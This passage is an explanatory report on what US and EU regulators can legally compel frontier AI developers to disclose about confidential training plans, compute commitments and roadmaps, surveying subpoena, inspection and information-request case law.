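# What Regulators Can Demand of AI Developers' Confidential Plans

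## What AI developers plan in secret, and why a regulator would ask

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide which artificial intelligence models to train long before anyone outside sees the result. Companies that train the largest and most capable models are called frontier developers. Most laws identify them by the amount of computation used in training, and some add a revenue test. The work from the first decision to the release takes many months and is recorded in budgets, chip orders, test results and launch calendars. Most of these records stay inside the company. The term "non-public plans" covers a developer's confidential documents about what it intends to do.

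Regulators can test a model that exists, but a plan is a harder case because the model may never be built and the company has so far done nothing wrong. Whether an official can still require the company to disclose its plans depends a good deal on which document the official wants and who will read it.

### From budget to release

A large training project starts as a budget for computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The documents at this stage are financial, such as forecasts, board papers and a spending ceiling. The budget is fairly firm, but the company may not decide what to train with it for a long time.

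Developers commit to chips and electricity early because suppliers need long notice. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), an analysis of the company's Form S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the US public. Some of these contracts are more binding than any internal plan. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. The deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is looser because either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. By November 10 Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to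 $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Epoch AI notes that investors lend money for data centers against a developer's promise of long-term payments, so lenders and suppliers already know something about its future capacity. The contracts determine how much computing the company will have, but not how it will use it. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that resource among training, research and customers.

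Meanwhile, researchers gather data and run small trials. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of how the group built six open models. The group made the key decisions about pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, by running small experiments first. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (how strongly the model adjusts at each step) across several model sizes, and it chose the mix of data by predicting test scores at full scale. A commercial developer's experiment logs and forecasts contain the same kind of information, and together they show how to build its model.

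Most of what developers spend on research and development compute goes to trials and other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share would be larger if measured in operations instead of dollars. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final training took under 4% of all compute for the speech model Moshi, a much smaller project. At the trial stage, then, a company has many tentative plans, and it drops a lot of them.

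A company's plans for a model are about as firm as they will ever be when the main training run starts. The company has set the chips aside, someone has approved the configuration, and the run will take months and a large part of the company's computing power, as Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Approval emails, decision logs and compute allocation records date from this point. Details can still change during the run. For example, the K2 Team trained its largest model in two phases and updated the data mix for the second.

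Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. Developers then adapt it through post-training. The K2 Team, for example, made five specialist versions of its largest model by rewarding success in areas such as search and tool use, merged them into one, tested the result, and then trained it again on the gaps the tests exposed. The team could not have written the details of that last round into a plan at the start, because they depended on the test results.

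By this stage, staff may already be using the model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. They point out that it may have no clear starting date, because people try a model, come to rely on it and give it wider permissions. The documents at this stage are access rules, usage logs and in-house risk assessments. If the developer releases the model, there are also launch schedules and published test results. Release is the first stage that outsiders can reliably see.

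### Strategy papers, compute plans, training intentions and roadmaps

A strategy paper sets out where the company wants to go and why. Parts of a strategy can become public without much harm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or building AI that improves its successors, the core business plan. He also reads it as warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it does not get there. A regulator can learn the company's motive from this, but hardly any dates. Internal versions are more sensitive because they may contain frank views about risk, competitors and governments.

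A compute plan sets out what chips, data centers and computing time a developer expects to have, when it will have them, and how it will divide them. A reader can work out from it how large a model the company could train and by when. Anthropic's totals are now public, but its division of them, which is the part a rival would want, is not.

The narrowest item is a training intention, meaning a decision or firm expectation that the developer will train a model of a certain scale or kind. It can fit in one sentence, such as "we will start a run above 10^26 operations in March", which gives a competitor little to copy. It is also the item a regulator can act on most directly.

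A roadmap is an internal timetable of expected models, capabilities and releases. It is very sensitive because rivals could use it to time their own launches and set their prices. It is also the least dependable of the four documents, because it includes forecasts of abilities that no one has yet measured. None of the four needs to describe the training method, so a regulator can learn what a company plans to train without learning how.

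### Working out the size of a run in advance

Several laws set a compute threshold, usually 10^25 or 10^26 training operations (single additions or multiplications), above which legal duties begin. A developer can tell whether a planned run will exceed the threshold by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, and the running time in seconds. That share, called utilization, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

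Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. Together they could do 10^20 operations a second. At 35% utilization they do 3.5 × 10^19. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds, so:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

The run passes 10^25 operations on its fourth day and 10^26 after about 33 days. Utilization is the doubtful input, but a lower figure would not change the result. Denain and Wu assume that utilization in pre-training lies between 15% and 35%, and even at 15% the total is about 1.2 × 10^26. They put the peak of one common chip, Nvidia's H800, at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, almost exactly the figure used here. To stay below 10^26 at 35% over the same 90 days, the company would have to use fewer than about 37,000 chips. Using 100,000 chips is also realistic, since Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed data center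 power that OpenAI has about 1.7 million.

So the company knows before training starts that it will exceed the threshold. Outsiders don't, because the chip count and running time are in its confidential compute plan. They also can't reliably extrapolate from earlier models. Epoch AI has pointed out that OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but that GPT-5 broke the pattern.

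A compute plan remains good evidence that a developer is preparing something large, but it is weaker evidence of what the finished model will be able to do. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that for years companies and regulators could roughly forecast a model's performance from the compute and data that went into pre-training. The forecast becomes less reliable as developers get more of their gains from other methods, among them "reasoning" models that spend more computation when they answer. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training behind many of those gains, also runs chips at much lower utilization. At 10% utilization, the same cluster would do only about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which taken alone is under the 10^26 line.

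### Four routes to the documents

A reporting duty requires companies to send an authority specified information at set times or after set events, for instance a notice some weeks before any training run above a threshold. Its main advantage is that companies must come forward, so officials don't have to guess who is planning what. Its weakness is that the reports may lack detail. Kwon and Casper observe that where the duty covers only summaries, regulators have to accept the company's description at face value.

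An information demand is a one-off order to a named company to hand over documents or answer questions, such as a subpoena or an EU request for information. It can cover drafts and emails that no standing report would include, but officials have to know whom to ask and roughly what for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an authority needs facts such as a company's training compute to show that a law covers the company, but cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has shown this. Officials can learn whom to ask from a register of developers, but not which models those developers run in-house.

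Regulators can send inspectors to a developer's site. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps inspectors at plants with real-time access to monitoring data. For data centers, Belfield discussed a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be running undeclared training, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. These checks can show what machines are doing now, but inspectors would also have to read documents and question staff to learn what a developer intends to do next year.

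In an independent audit, a private third party sees the confidential material and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the records an auditor might see, including compute allocation logs, board minutes and decision logs. It sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the two lower levels, which cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and $1 million or more respectively, an auditor cannot detect an undisclosed training run. At the third level, an auditor could find a major one by comparing declared compute with logged compute. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level not yet feasible, and possible in early 2027 at best. To limit leaks, they suggest on-site work and "clean teams", people who see the secrets but are kept out of decisions in which they could use them. Leaks remain a worry where several developers share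 one auditor. Auditing also largely tests what a company claims, so a developer that has made no statement about its future models gives the auditor little to verify.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Some writers use "transparency" for any disclosure, including a private one to an authority. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word for information that everyone can see. The distinction matters for plans because a regulator bound to secrecy can receive details that would be valuable to a competitor. Publishing a plan lets researchers, journalists and customers criticize it, but publication can't be undone.

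On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for its share offering to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. In the almost five months between, officials could question the company and it could revise its text without rivals seeing. Even so, officials did not get everything early. *Anthropic's S-1* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations, where a reader would look for the size of the compute commitments, stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing. A total of $895.4 billion did not appear until the amendment of November 2.

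### The basic case for asking, and the difficulty

The argument for asking starts with timing. Belfield wrote in 2024 that people often learn what a model can do only after training. A US executive order then called for notice of the largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the reasoning does not depend on it. If a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems, an authority that first hears of it on release day has had no time to prepare tests, find qualified staff or warn anyone, and someone may already have stolen the model. Companies also use models before release. Kwon and Casper describe companies running models in-house with fewer safeguards than customers get, including versions designed to comply with any request, and sometimes with the power to change code or launch training runs. This internal use produces no customer complaints or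 press coverage, and it shapes later models.

Plans are still awkward to regulate. They change, often for good reasons, so a company that reports its intentions honestly in March may appear to have lied by June unless the rules allow for corrections. They are also valuable. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a leader's results for a fraction of the original cost, and Kwon and Casper take seriously the fear that a government file will leak through a security breach or a public-records request. A company that expects officials to read its roadmap also has a reason to write a vaguer one. Officials who demand documents can usually point to a suspected breach or a defined subject, but an intention to train a large model is not by itself a breach or evidence of one. If they ask for everything a developer is thinking of doing in the hope of finding some wrongdoing,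 the developer's lawyers will object that the request is a fishing expedition.

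## How United States courts limited demands for company papers, 1906 to 2026

For more than a century, American companies have objected to government demands for their papers, usually by citing the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Early in the twentieth century, the Supreme Court treated a sweeping demand for papers almost like a police search of the office. By 1950 it had moved a long way from that position, and an agency with clear statutory authority now usually gets the documents it asks for. None of the main cases concerned artificial intelligence, but a judge deciding whether a developer must hand over its non-public plans would start from them.

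### The case against fishing, 1906 to 1924

In 1905 a federal grand jury in New York, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, was investigating possible antitrust violations in the tobacco trade. A subpoena ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of the licorice maker MacAndrews & Forbes, to testify and bring the company's agreements and correspondence with six other firms since its founding, along with letters from more than a dozen others. He refused to produce the papers or answer questions, and the judge ordered him into custody for contempt.

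In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a corporation cannot withhold its books by claiming an individual's right against self-incrimination, but that the Fourth Amendment does protect it. The Court found a subpoena for practically all of a company's papers, with no act of Congress to authorize it, as indefensible as a search warrant in the same terms. The justices doubted that the company could have carried on business without the papers, and they wanted prosecutors to show some need for so many of them, for instance by questioning witnesses first. Despite the subpoena's breadth, the Court upheld the contempt order against Hale, the witness, because he had refused to answer any questions at all.

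Prosecutors could respond by narrowing their subpoenas. In *In re American Sugar Refining Co*, a federal court refused to punish a sugar company for ignoring a subpoena that was "far too sweeping", in the words of the *Hale* decision. By then the government had served another subpoena for two named books, which the company also challenged.

The best-known criticism of fishing expeditions also comes from a tobacco case, *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to stop unfair competition, had received complaints that American Tobacco and P. Lorillard were controlling the resale prices of their products. The Senate had also asked it to investigate the tobacco market. The FTC demanded that American Tobacco let the commission's agents read every letter and telegram it exchanged with wholesale customers during 1921. It demanded the same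 from P. Lorillard, plus correspondence with salesmen and trade associations. Both companies refused.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, said that anyone who respected the Fourth Amendment would be reluctant to believe that Congress had let an agency direct "fishing expeditions into private papers" in case they held evidence of crime. The rest of his reasoning relied on the statute, which gave the FTC access to "documentary evidence". Holmes read this to mean documents that are evidence, not all documents, so the FTC had to show some reason to think the letters contained evidence. Its complaints seemed to rest on hearsay or suspicion, although the Court added that even sworn evidence would not have justified such a general demand. Holmes also said that trading across state lines did not make a company's affairs public, although a railroad's affairs might by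 then have been public.

*American Tobacco* protects companies less than its language suggests. Holmes declined to decide whether Congress could authorize such a search. He said only that he would not read a statute to authorize one without the most explicit language. The ruling is therefore mainly about how to read statutes, and Congress can write a more explicit one.

### Suspicion becomes unnecessary, 1943 to 1950

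The Court began to loosen these limits during the Second World War. Endicott Johnson made shoes for the federal government, and a 1936 law on government contracts, the Walsh-Healey Act, required it to pay minimum wages on that work. Labor Secretary Frances Perkins subpoenaed payroll records from company plants that made parts and materials for the shoes. The company replied that the law did not cover those plants, and the trial judge wanted to settle that question before enforcing the subpoena. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the judge should have enforced it. The Court reasoned that Congress had left Perkins to decide first whom the law covered, and that the payrolls were not plainly irrelevant to any lawful purpose.

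The ruling largely solves Kwon and Casper's circular problem of proving that a law covers a company. American courts generally order a company to produce the facts that determine coverage if a statute lets the agency investigate coverage. A developer could not defeat such a demand simply by asserting that all its planned runs fall below the compute threshold.

In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld subpoenas for newspaper publishers' records against a Fourth Amendment challenge. The federal administrator of the wage laws wanted to learn whether the Fair Labor Standards Act covered the publishers and whether they were complying. The publishers called the subpoenas a fishing expedition because nobody had charged them with anything. The Court reasoned that no official had entered their offices or seized anything, so any "search" was only figurative. It held that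 the Constitution required an inquiry that Congress had authorized, relevant documents, and a demand that was not too broad or vague, but not a pending charge or the kind of evidence that police need for a warrant. Congress had borrowed the wage law's subpoena power from section 9 of the FTC Act, which contains the "documentary evidence" wording that Holmes had read narrowly in 1924.

The modern test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop anticompetitive pricing practices. After a court of appeals affirmed the order and the companies reported on their compliance, the FTC demanded further reports to check that they were still complying. The companies argued that supervising the order was now the court's job and that the FTC was on a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson rejected both arguments. He compared the agency to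 a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a breach or just to be assured that there is none. According to Punch and Jurists' case digest, *U.S. v. Morton Salt Co*, judges should approve a demand for corporate documents when the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. Lawyers call this the reasonable relevance test.

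Jackson then wrote, in a remark agencies have quoted ever since, that even if a request rests on nothing more than "official curiosity," law enforcement agencies have a legitimate right to satisfy themselves that corporate behavior is consistent with the law and the public interest. He added that an investigation can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter properly under inquiry, that it exceeds the agency's power. The companies in *Morton Salt* were also already bound by a specific order. A developer's lawyers could fairly raise both points, but later courts have applied the test to companies with no such history and have seldom used the limit.

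### Purpose and burden

The Morton Salt test does not consider the agency's motives. The Supreme Court addressed them in *United States v. Powell* (1964), after the Internal Revenue Service sought to re-examine a laundry company's records for two tax years. The normal deadline for collecting more tax for those years had passed, so the agency could reopen them only if there had been fraud, and it would not explain why it suspected any. The Court did not require an explanation, but it set four conditions: the investigation must have a legitimate purpose, the inquiry must be relevant to that purpose, the agency must not already have the information, and it must have followed the required administrative steps.

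Once the agency has shown this much, usually with a short sworn statement from an official, the taxpayer must show that enforcement would abuse the court's process. The Court's examples of abuse were a summons meant to harass the taxpayer or to pressure him into settling another dispute. Courts have also applied the *Powell* conditions to other agencies' demands. The conditions help a company that can prove bad faith, but they do little for one that merely finds a question unwelcome.

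A company can also object that a demand is too burdensome, and *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) is the leading case on that objection. The FTC was investigating whether natural gas producers had understated their reserves, and it subpoenaed their internal estimates. A trial judge narrowed the demands, but the full bench of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, mostly restored them. It held that some burden is to be expected, that the company has to prove the burden unreasonable, and that judges should not narrow a lawful and relevant demand unless compliance threatens to "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder" the company's normal operations. That standard is hard to meet for a company with thousands of engineers and good search tools. The reserve estimates were also confidential, commercially sensitive forecasts, which makes *Texaco* one of the closer parallels to a demand for a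 compute plan.

In practice, the results favor the agencies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, says courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency subpoena in the ordinary course. But enforcement is not automatic. District judges apply the three classic tests to each demand, and *Federal Agency Investigations*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, found no convenient rule of thumb for them. Companies also have some bargaining power, because the FTC and most other federal agencies cannot punish a refusal themselves and must ask a judge to enforce the demand. Before they do, company lawyers and agency staff commonly negotiate over dates, search terms and which employees' files to include.

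### Entering premises

The same courts are much stricter when officials want to enter a business than when they demand its papers. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so the owner refused to let him into the working area. The safety statute allowed inspections without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that this part of the law violated the Fourth Amendment.

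The warrant that the Court required is easier to get than a criminal one. An inspector can get it by showing evidence of a particular violation, or by showing that the agency picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the distribution of workers across industries. The purpose is to have someone other than the inspector decide who gets inspected and how far the inspection goes. An AI inspectorate could meet this standard by writing rules in advance, such as a rule that it will visit every site above a certain power capacity once a year in random order.

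Some businesses must admit inspectors without a warrant. The Court had already applied this rule to liquor sellers and gun dealers, and in *New York v. Burger* (1987) it added junkyards that take cars apart. Police officers went to Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his register of vehicles. He had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen cars and parts. The Court held that owners in closely regulated industries have a reduced expectation of privacy. A warrantless inspection of such a business is lawful if the government has a substantial interest in the regulation, surprise inspections are necessary to make it work, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. The New York law met the last condition because it told owners that inspections would happen and who could conduct them, and limited inspections to business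 hours and to vehicles, parts and records.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow this exception is. The city required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Court had put only four industries in that class in 45 years (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards), and that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. The city therefore had to let hotelkeepers have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before punishing them for refusing it. Officers could still write out a subpoena on the spot, and they could guard the register while the review was pending if they feared that someone would alter it.

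*Patel* also explains why courts treat entry differently from demands for papers. A company that receives a subpoena can object, wait for the agency to go to court, and argue its case before any official has read a page. A manager with an inspector in the lobby has no such opportunity unless the law creates one. The law thus protects a hotel register or a plumbing shop more carefully than a developer's roadmap, although the roadmap is far more revealing. The courts are concerned with officials who act with no one checking them first, and the subpoena procedure already includes a check.

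Frontier AI development would be hard to classify as a closely regulated industry in 2026. It arguably poses more of the inherent risk Sotomayor described than hotels do. But the Court also looked for a history of detailed regulation, and the laws specific to AI developers are recent and mostly require them to publish documents and report incidents. Officials who wanted to inspect a developer's offices or data centers without consent would probably need a warrant or a review procedure, and proposals in Congress to put government evaluators inside these companies face the same objection.

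### Demands made in retaliation

All these safeguards assume that the company can wait for the agency to go to court, and judges have usually required companies to wait when the demand is federal. When iron, steel and coal companies sued to block an FTC order for monthly reports, the Supreme Court dismissed the suit in *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927) because the companies would suffer no harm until the government tried to enforce the order. That reasoning fails if a demand causes harm while it is still pending, which was the deciding issue in two recent disputes.

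On November 16, 2023, Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the press, reported that corporate advertisements had appeared next to antisemitic posts on the social network X. X, owned by Elon Musk, sued the group, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded documents from it. Federal courts blocked both state demands as probable retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a sixteen-page civil investigative demand, its version of a subpoena, in twenty categories. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the demand covered the group's method for evaluating news sources, its regular budgets and financial statements, and all documents about thirteen other organizations that track or rate websites. The demand did not explain the suspected violation, although the FTC's own statute requires it to.

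Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to enforce its demand, and in August 2025 a trial judge temporarily barred enforcement. To win such a case, a plaintiff must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government responded in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC disputed only the last point. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, but the evidence against them in this case was unusually strong. Before taking the post, the FTC's chairman had promised to investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to the "radical left", and he then hired senior staff who had publicly insulted Media Matters. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the judge's order.

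The group had also shown that it was already being harmed, since other organizations had stopped working with it and its editors were avoiding stories about the FTC. The appeals judges stressed that their decision was preliminary, that the facts were probably unique, and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". They never ruled on the full appeal. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, which records legal actions against journalists, reports that the FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026 and told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters first opposed ending the appeal, but in May it announced a binding settlement in which it says the FTC agreed never to reissue the demand or send a substantially similar one (Media Matters, 2026).

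The other dispute reached the Supreme Court. First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023 the state's attorney general served it with a subpoena for 28 categories of documents, one of them with 29 subcategories. The subpoena covered records showing the name, address, phone number and employer of everyone who had donated since January 2021 by any means other than one web page. His office had received no complaints from the public about the group. He later said he wanted to ask a sample of donors whether the group had misled them.

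In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, decided on April 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that First Choice could challenge a state's subpoena for its donors' names in federal court. The state argued that First Choice couldn't sue yet because the subpoena had no force until a state judge enforced it. The Court found that the group had already been injured, because a demand for donors' names discourages people from giving as soon as the state makes it. The state also offered to keep the names confidential, but Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that the pressure comes from officials knowing the names, whether or not the public ever learns them.

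The ruling settled only whether the lawsuit could go ahead. The next day, the state's new attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, asked the state court to move ahead with deciding whether the subpoena was enforceable. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes her letter in *Blue State Continues Attacking Pregnancy Centers After Recent Supreme Court Ruling* (2026). On June 15, First Choice again asked the federal trial judge to block the subpoena, in a brief published by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), the legal group representing it. *Anti-Abortion Group Renews Bid To Block NJ's Info Demand* (Baranauckas, 2026) reports that the motion calls the demand retaliatory, an accusation the Supreme Court did not rule on.

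New Jersey had warned that a win for First Choice would bring a flood of suits from the thousands of businesses that receive similar subpoenas. The US Justice Department, which supported First Choice, expected a small effect because only groups with similar First Amendment claims would benefit (AP, *Supreme Court sides with anti-abortion center raising First Amendment fears*, 2026). The department also said that different rules govern subpoenas from federal agencies (Fritze, *Supreme Court lets faith-based pregnancy centers fight subpoena on First Amendment grounds*, 2026). The Supreme Court did distinguish the federal cases, in which the recipients complained only of harm they might suffer later and would eventually get a hearing in federal court anyway.

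The First Choice and Media Matters disputes offer limited help to a developer that wants to keep its roadmap secret. The developer fears that a rival will see the document, and a confidentiality order reduces that risk, though it could not cure the harm to First Choice's donors. Whether a state takes property when it forces a company to reveal a trade secret is a separate question. The cases would matter more to a developer that had publicly criticized the administration or a state's AI policy and then received a broad, unexplained demand. It would need evidence of motive about as strong as Media Matters had, and officials do not usually reveal that much publicly.

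### Two demands for a developer's plans

Suppose an agency sends a frontier developer two demands. The broad one is for "all strategic documents". The narrow one is for records sufficient to show the start date and expected size of every training run that the company plans to start in the next six months and expects to exceed 10^26 operations.

| Test | "All strategic documents" | Runs above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months |
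|---|---|---|
| Authority (*Morton Salt*) | Doubtful, because the files would cover hiring, pricing, acquisitions and much else | Depends on whether a statute gives the agency a task to which future runs matter |
| Definiteness (*Hale*, *Morton Salt*) | Fails. Staff could not tell which papers count as strategic, and the demand has no dates | Passes. It has a number, a period and a list of facts |
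| Relevance (*American Tobacco*, *Morton Salt*) | Fails for most of the papers, whatever the inquiry | Passes if the inquiry concerns large training runs |
| Purpose and steps (*Powell*) | Looks like a search for something to investigate, and probably includes papers the government already has | Passes if the agency states its purpose and follows its own procedure |
| Burden (*Texaco*) | Heavy, though the company would have to prove disruption with evidence | Light, because the compute plan and a few approvals would answer it |
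| Retaliation (*Media Matters*) | Breadth without explanation would support an accusation of bad motive | Harder to attack, but still unlawful if the motive was punishment |

Neither demand would entitle officials to enter the building and look for the records themselves.

The agency could quickly fix most of the problems with the broad demand by asking only for board papers and compute plans from the past year that discuss runs above the threshold. That would remove the vagueness and much of the burden. Redrafting would not give the agency authority it lacks, however. Relevance also depends on authority, because a judge measures it against the agency's inquiry, which can extend only as far as the statute allows.

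A demand for the same few records can be within an agency's power or beyond it. Suppose a developer has publicly promised to test for dangerous abilities before every run above 10^26 operations, and the FTC suspects that the promise is false. Congress has told the FTC to prevent deceptive business practices, and a list of planned runs with no tests scheduled beforehand would be evidence of deception. A court would very probably order the company to produce that list.

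If the FTC instead wanted the same list because it worried that the next model would help people build weapons, the records and the cost of producing them would be unchanged, but the company would argue that Congress told the FTC to protect consumers and competition, not national security. The FTC would have a reasonable reply, because Section 6 of its statute lets it investigate the "business, conduct, practices and management" of most companies in interstate commerce and require answers under oath to specific questions, and it used that power to demand the reports in *Morton Salt*. A court could accept this argument, or it could follow Holmes and refuse to read so broad a power into general words.

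*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports the cautious reading for AI regulation as a whole. It concludes that agencies will need new legislation because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a matter of great economic or political importance. Its main examples are licenses for AI models and secrecy rules for research, which restrict companies far more than a demand for information does. The argument is therefore weaker against an information demand, though probably strong enough to cause months of litigation, and the training run would have started by the time that ended. The Commerce Department's demand for notice of large training runs raised the same issue, because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supply.

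The question would be much easier under a statute written for this purpose. If Congress required safety tests before any training run above 10^26 operations and let an agency investigate compliance, the agency could demand the list from every likely developer without suspecting any of them, because it would only be seeking the kind of assurance Jackson thought a regulator could seek. A subpoena would still be an awkward tool. It covers only records that already exist, so it might miss a training plan that nobody has written down unless the agency can also require answers to questions. The list would be out of date within weeks, and the agency would have to send a new demand every six months to every company it thought might be planning a run.

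## How European courts limited requests for information, 1989 to 2026

When the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, orders a company to hand over documents, it must state in writing which breach it suspects. It can ask only for information that might help show whether the suspicion is correct. American agencies, unlike the Commission, can demand documents just to assure themselves that nobody is breaking the law.

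The Commission's main power to request information comes from Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, which lets it require "all necessary information" from companies. It can send a simple request, which a company may decline, or adopt a binding decision and fine a company that refuses. A binding decision must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and the deadline. Under the necessity test, which comes from these provisions, the Commission must need the information for its stated purpose, and the request must be proportionate to that purpose. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

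### Questions that ask for a confession

In the 1980s the Commission suspected plastics makers of fixing prices and sharing out sales, and it ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer a list of questions. Orkem claimed a right not to give evidence against itself. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice found no such general right for companies in competition cases. Orkem had to supply facts and existing documents even if the Commission could use them against it. But the Commission could not force the company to give answers that amounted to admitting a breach, because the Commission had to prove the breach itself.

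The Court held that Orkem had to give factual information about the producers' meetings, but did not have to describe every step the producers had considered or taken together to support price rises, or explain how they allotted sales targets. By answering those questions, Orkem would have admitted that the producers had an agreement.

*Orkem* therefore protects explanations more than documents. If the Commission suspected two frontier developers of secretly agreeing to delay their next models, each would have to hand over its existing roadmap, even if the dates in it were incriminating, but would not have to write an explanation of how the agreement worked.

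### Inspections that strayed from their subject

A few weeks before *Orkem*, the Court of Justice had held in *Hoechst v Commission* (1989) that EU law protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities. Commission inspectors can arrive unannounced, but they need help from the national police if a company resists, and in some countries the police need a judge's permission.

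*Roquette Frères* (2002) settled what a national judge may ask of the Commission before authorizing force in an inspection. The Commission suspected a French starch producer of joining a cartel, and a judge in Lille authorized force in case the company resisted. Roquette complained that the judge had seen no evidence. The Court of Justice held that a national judge can't demand the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is needed. The judge must still check that force would not be arbitrary or excessive, so the Commission has to explain what it suspects, how it thinks the company is involved, and what kind of evidence gives it reasonable grounds. If the explanation is not detailed enough, the judge should ask for more before refusing.

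The subject stated in the Commission's decision also limits what inspectors may look for. In January 2009 inspectors searched the cable maker Nexans under a decision covering electric cables in general. The General Court found in *Nexans v Commission* (2012) that the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect a cartel only in high-voltage underwater and underground cables, and it annulled the decision for all other cables. The judges reasoned that a suspicion about one product would otherwise let officials search a company's whole business for any breach.

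In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two inspections that the Commission had ordered using documents found during an earlier one. The decision ordering the first inspection was sound. It sent inspectors to the German railway company in March 2011 to look into rebates on electricity for trains. Before they left, however, the Commission also told them about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary that ran freight terminals, and they found papers about the terminals. Officials may act on evidence they come across by chance, but these inspectors knew what else to look for, and the company could not defend itself on the terminals because the decision mentioned only electricity.

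The Court refused to go further and require a judge's warrant before every inspection, because it considered a full review afterwards to be enough. European companies therefore have less protection than American ones when inspectors arrive, since *Barlow's* gives most US businesses the right to insist on a warrant.

### A long questionnaire with a vague purpose

In March 2011 the Commission sent HeidelbergCement, a German building materials company, a binding questionnaire about cement and related products. It required very detailed figures on many domestic and international transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The Commission explained only that it suspected restrictions on trade, market sharing, price coordination and "related" practices in a long list of products.

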